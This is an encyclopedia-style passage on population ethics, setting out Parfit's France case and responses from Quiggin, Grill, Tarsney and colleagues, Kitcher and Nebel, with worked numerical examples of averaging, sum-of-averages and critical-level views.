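Quiggin also appeals to a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose a social order knowing they will live in it but not in what position. He argues that the veil cannot work if they must also consider the infinitely many possible people who never exist. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone has the best prospects where the average is highest, which in a long enough future means the world with only France. But this person assumes they will exist in either future, and most people in the first future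 would not exist in the second.

Carruthers makes the same objection to a veil-of-ignorance argument about the Risky Policy. He compares the chooser to someone who favours reserving offices for men because he assumes he will be a man. He also concedes that people who do not assume they will exist cannot make a rational choice.

Critics object that averaging would favour one very happy person over a large population that is almost as happy. Quiggin replies that humans are social animals and solitary people do not live well. He cites an estimate by Charlie Stross that a modern civilisation needs at least 100 million people. France has fewer than 70 million, so by that estimate the French could not keep the standard of living that Parfit gives them.

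Quiggin adds that Parfit's arguments depend on situations that could never arise in a real political community. Parfit had answered this kind of complaint in his 1986 essay. If only preventing suffering matters, then painlessly destroying all life on Earth would be best. Someone who holds this view cannot defend it by saying that nobody can do this, because the view still implies that it would be best. Parfit rejects test cases only if we cannot imagine them. He rejects Robert Nozick's "Utility Monster", a being who gains more happiness from any resources than other people lose by giving them up, because its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as ours. A world inhabited only by the French is much easier to imagine.

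Quiggin returned to the subject in *Utilitarianism* (2026), where he blames the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick for the idea that a population should grow until its total happiness is as high as possible. He says earlier utilitarians counted existing people and the children who would actually be born, but not hypothetical additional people. Chris Bertram objected in the comments that the Non-Identity Problem leaves no clear line between these groups, because who will be born depends on what people choose.

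Quiggin answered that parents should give a new child equal weight if they have it, and no weight if they do not. Bertram then accused him of restricting the theory's scope just to avoid absurd results. Quiggin replied that the search for an ethical theory with sound axioms, tight logic and unlimited scope is doomed. He can therefore say that his principle was never meant for a case like France, but this doesn't answer Parfit's question about which future is better.

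### Averaging within birth periods

Grill changes the formula instead. On his Sum of Averages View, we sort people by when they were born, average the lifetime welfare of each group, and add up the averages:

value = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

Here a₁ is the average welfare of people born in the first period, a₂ is the average for those born in the second, and so on. A period might be a year. The ancient Egyptians were born in other periods, so their welfare doesn't affect whether a birth today is good. A longer future is also better, as long as the averages are positive.

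Grill sorts people by time of birth because the alternatives can count an early death as an improvement. Suppose we average the lifetime welfare of everyone alive in each year, then add up the yearly averages. Two people are born in the same year. One lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90. The other could also live to 80, with a welfare of 50, or die at 70 with a welfare of 48. The sum is 5,600 if the second person lives to 80 and 5,730 if they die at 70. Sorting people by year of death has the same problem. If we sort them by year of birth, an earlier death can affect the sum only by changing how good the life was.

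This view reaches the verdict Parfit rejected much sooner than ordinary averaging does. With the original invented numbers, and a generation as the period, the running totals are:

| Generations counted | First future | Second future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.10 | 80.18 |
| 2 | 180.20 | 178.18 |
| 3 | 270.30 | 276.18 |

On Grill's sum, the second future leads from the third generation, whereas on the ordinary average it leads only from the 128th. Grill's sum gives every generation the same weight, however few people are in it, so the other nations' huge last generation delays the second future's lead only briefly. If only one village survived and its people lived at 98, the second future would still take the lead in the third generation.

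Grill would average only future lives that are worth living. He thinks the welfare of people who already exist matters in its own right, and that a life worse than nothing should never count as an improvement. With this restriction, the second future leads from the first new generation, by 98 to 90.1. The harm to people now alive would count separately, and Grill leaves open how to weigh it. But the lead grows by 7.9 with each generation, so if the two are added together, a long enough future outweighs any fixed penalty for that harm.

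Grill admits that his view does not weaken the objection that averaging favours very small populations. His extreme example is a world with only one person alive at a time, who lives happily and clones herself on her deathbed. He replies that such a world would lack culture, diversity and complexity, which have value in themselves. For readers who still want more people, he suggests a separate bonus for numbers. Perhaps the first million good lives to begin in each period would count towards it, each a little less than the one before. This would make little difference to the France case. If the contribution of each birth falls steadily to zero at the millionth, half a million births a year give three quarters of the full bonus, and France has more births than that.

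Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) raise a different problem in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, a reply in the same journal. They describe a change that makes everyone worse off but raises the sum of averages. The same three people exist either way. The change delays one person's birth until the next period and lowers each person's welfare by one unit.

| | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
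| Born in period 1 | Two people, at 21 and 31 (average 26) | One person, at 30 |
| Born in period 2 | One person, at 11 | Two people, at 10 and 20 (average 15) |
| Sum of averages | 37 | 45 |

The delayed person is below average in period 1 and above average in period 2, so the move raises both averages. Ordinary averaging gives the opposite result, because the average over all three people falls from 21 to 20. Grill had accepted that the timing of births could matter, because he thinks it is better for every generation to do well than for only some to do well, but nobody's welfare changed in his example. The objection applies even if the same person is born slightly later, rather than a different person being conceived months later. If the periods are years, delaying a birth until just after midnight on New Year's Eve is enough.

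Tarsney and colleagues also argue that the Egypt objection returns in another form. An ancient Mesoamerican woman might have had a child whose life was worth living but below the average for its birth period, because the Egyptians of the time were prosperous. On Grill's view, her having the child would have been bad, although she could never have heard of Egypt.

Grill bases the formula on his belief that we care about future people collectively. He says we hope that people born in 2100 will have good lives, but not that there will be many of them. Tarsney and colleagues agree that such intuitions are common but doubt that averaging captures them. On these intuitions, adding one more ordinary life should be neutral, but on Grill's view it is neutral only if the person's welfare exactly matches the average for their birth period.

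### Giving some weight to numbers

According to Tarsney and colleagues, economists often add up the average welfare in each period, partly out of convenience and tradition. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper on extinction risk, uses a parameter, θ, that runs from 0, where only the average in each period matters, to 1, where total welfare matters. Values in between represent intermediate views.

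One way to build such a scale is to multiply each generation's average by its size raised to the power θ. In the France example, a generation in the first future is 101 times the size of a French one, so a θ of 0.02 is enough to make each generation of the first future worth more than its counterpart in the second. But any θ above zero also brings back the Repugnant Conclusion, because the multiplier has no upper limit. At 0.02, a population living at level 1 would be better than one living at level 100 if it were more than 10^100 times as large.

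Kitcher (2000), in *Parfit's Puzzle*, describes a compromise between total and average welfare. Below a threshold population, a world's value is its total welfare. Above it, the value is the average multiplied by the threshold number, so adding people helps only if it raises the average. Kitcher allows the threshold to be vague. He thinks the compromise deals with Parfit's cases against averaging, because they involve worlds with very few people.

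The France case does not fit that description, since even France would have billions of people over 10,000 years. If the threshold is lower than France's total, Kitcher's compromise, like averaging, implies that the second future is better. If the threshold is higher than the number of people in either future, the compromise implies the opposite, but the same problem would arise in a larger version of the case where the surviving nation has enough people to pass the threshold.

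### What it costs to give up averaging

The Total Principle ranks the first future far above the second, but it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. According to the principle, ten billion people at level 100 would be worse than a little over a trillion at level 1. Parfit imagines lives at level 1 as painless but drab, with nothing in them except "muzak and potatoes".

Rejecting the Total Principle does not remove the difficulty, because Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox leads towards it without that principle. In outcome A, everyone has a welfare level of 100. A+ adds a separate group of the same size at 50. If A+ then changes to what Parfit calls Divided B, where both groups are at 80, the worse-off people gain 30 each and the better-off lose 20 each. The benefits are greater than the losses, and there is more equality. Someone who denies that this change is an improvement seems to think that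 the best-off people matter most.

If the two groups then meet, the result is B, which is just as good as Divided B. So B is better than A+, and if Parfit is right that A+ is not worse than A, B cannot be worse than A. Yet most people think an outcome is worse if it has twice as many people and all of them are worse off.

*Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (Nebel 2015) gives a version that leads directly to lives barely worth living. Ten billion people live at level 100. Adding more than 980 billion people at level 1 brings the average below 2. If everyone, original and added, instead lived at level 2, the average would rise and all inequality would disappear, so this seems to be an improvement. If adding the people at level 1 left the world at least as good as before, the final world is better than the original one.

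An averager can reject the argument's first step because the added people lower the average. This reply relies on the claim that good lives can make an outcome worse simply because other people live better, which Parfit attacks with the France case.

Many philosophers want a principle that is separable, meaning that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. Averaging is not separable, because adding someone with a welfare level of 90 raises the average if everyone else is at 80 but lowers it if everyone else is at 95.

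The same feature causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (Gustafsson and Spears 2023) shows that maximising the expected average can go against the interests of everyone a choice affects. For example, suppose Ann will certainly exist, and nine other people will exist only if a fair coin lands heads. A treatment would raise her welfare by 10 on heads and lower it by 2 on tails, without affecting anyone else. Her expected gain is 4. But the average rises by only 1 on heads, when there are ten people, and falls by 2 on tails, when she is alone. The expected average therefore falls by 0.5.

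Tarsney and colleagues explain that full separability, combined with a few other common assumptions, leads to theories that add up a value for each life. The Total Principle is one such theory. Critical-level views also add up values, but first subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare. With the invented numbers, these views rank the first future higher in every generation if that amount is below about 90. A critical level of 10 would also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because each life at level 1 would then count as −9.

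However, such a view implies that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones, which Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion. At a critical level of 10, one person at −5 counts as −15, while four people at 5 count as −20. Averaging has the same fault. If ten people live at 10, adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, but adding ten people at 5 lowers it to 7.5.

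Some philosophers replace the single critical level with a range. Adding a life whose welfare falls within the range makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. Nebel points out that if the range starts at zero, a vast population of lives barely worth living is no longer better than ten billion excellent lives, but it is not worse either. He thinks a revised form of averaging, though problematic, is worth taking seriously and better captures the intuition that creating happy people is neutral.

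*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) reexamines whether the standard axioms of population ethics are compatible. It reports a positive result but concedes that this result is not an acceptable solution.
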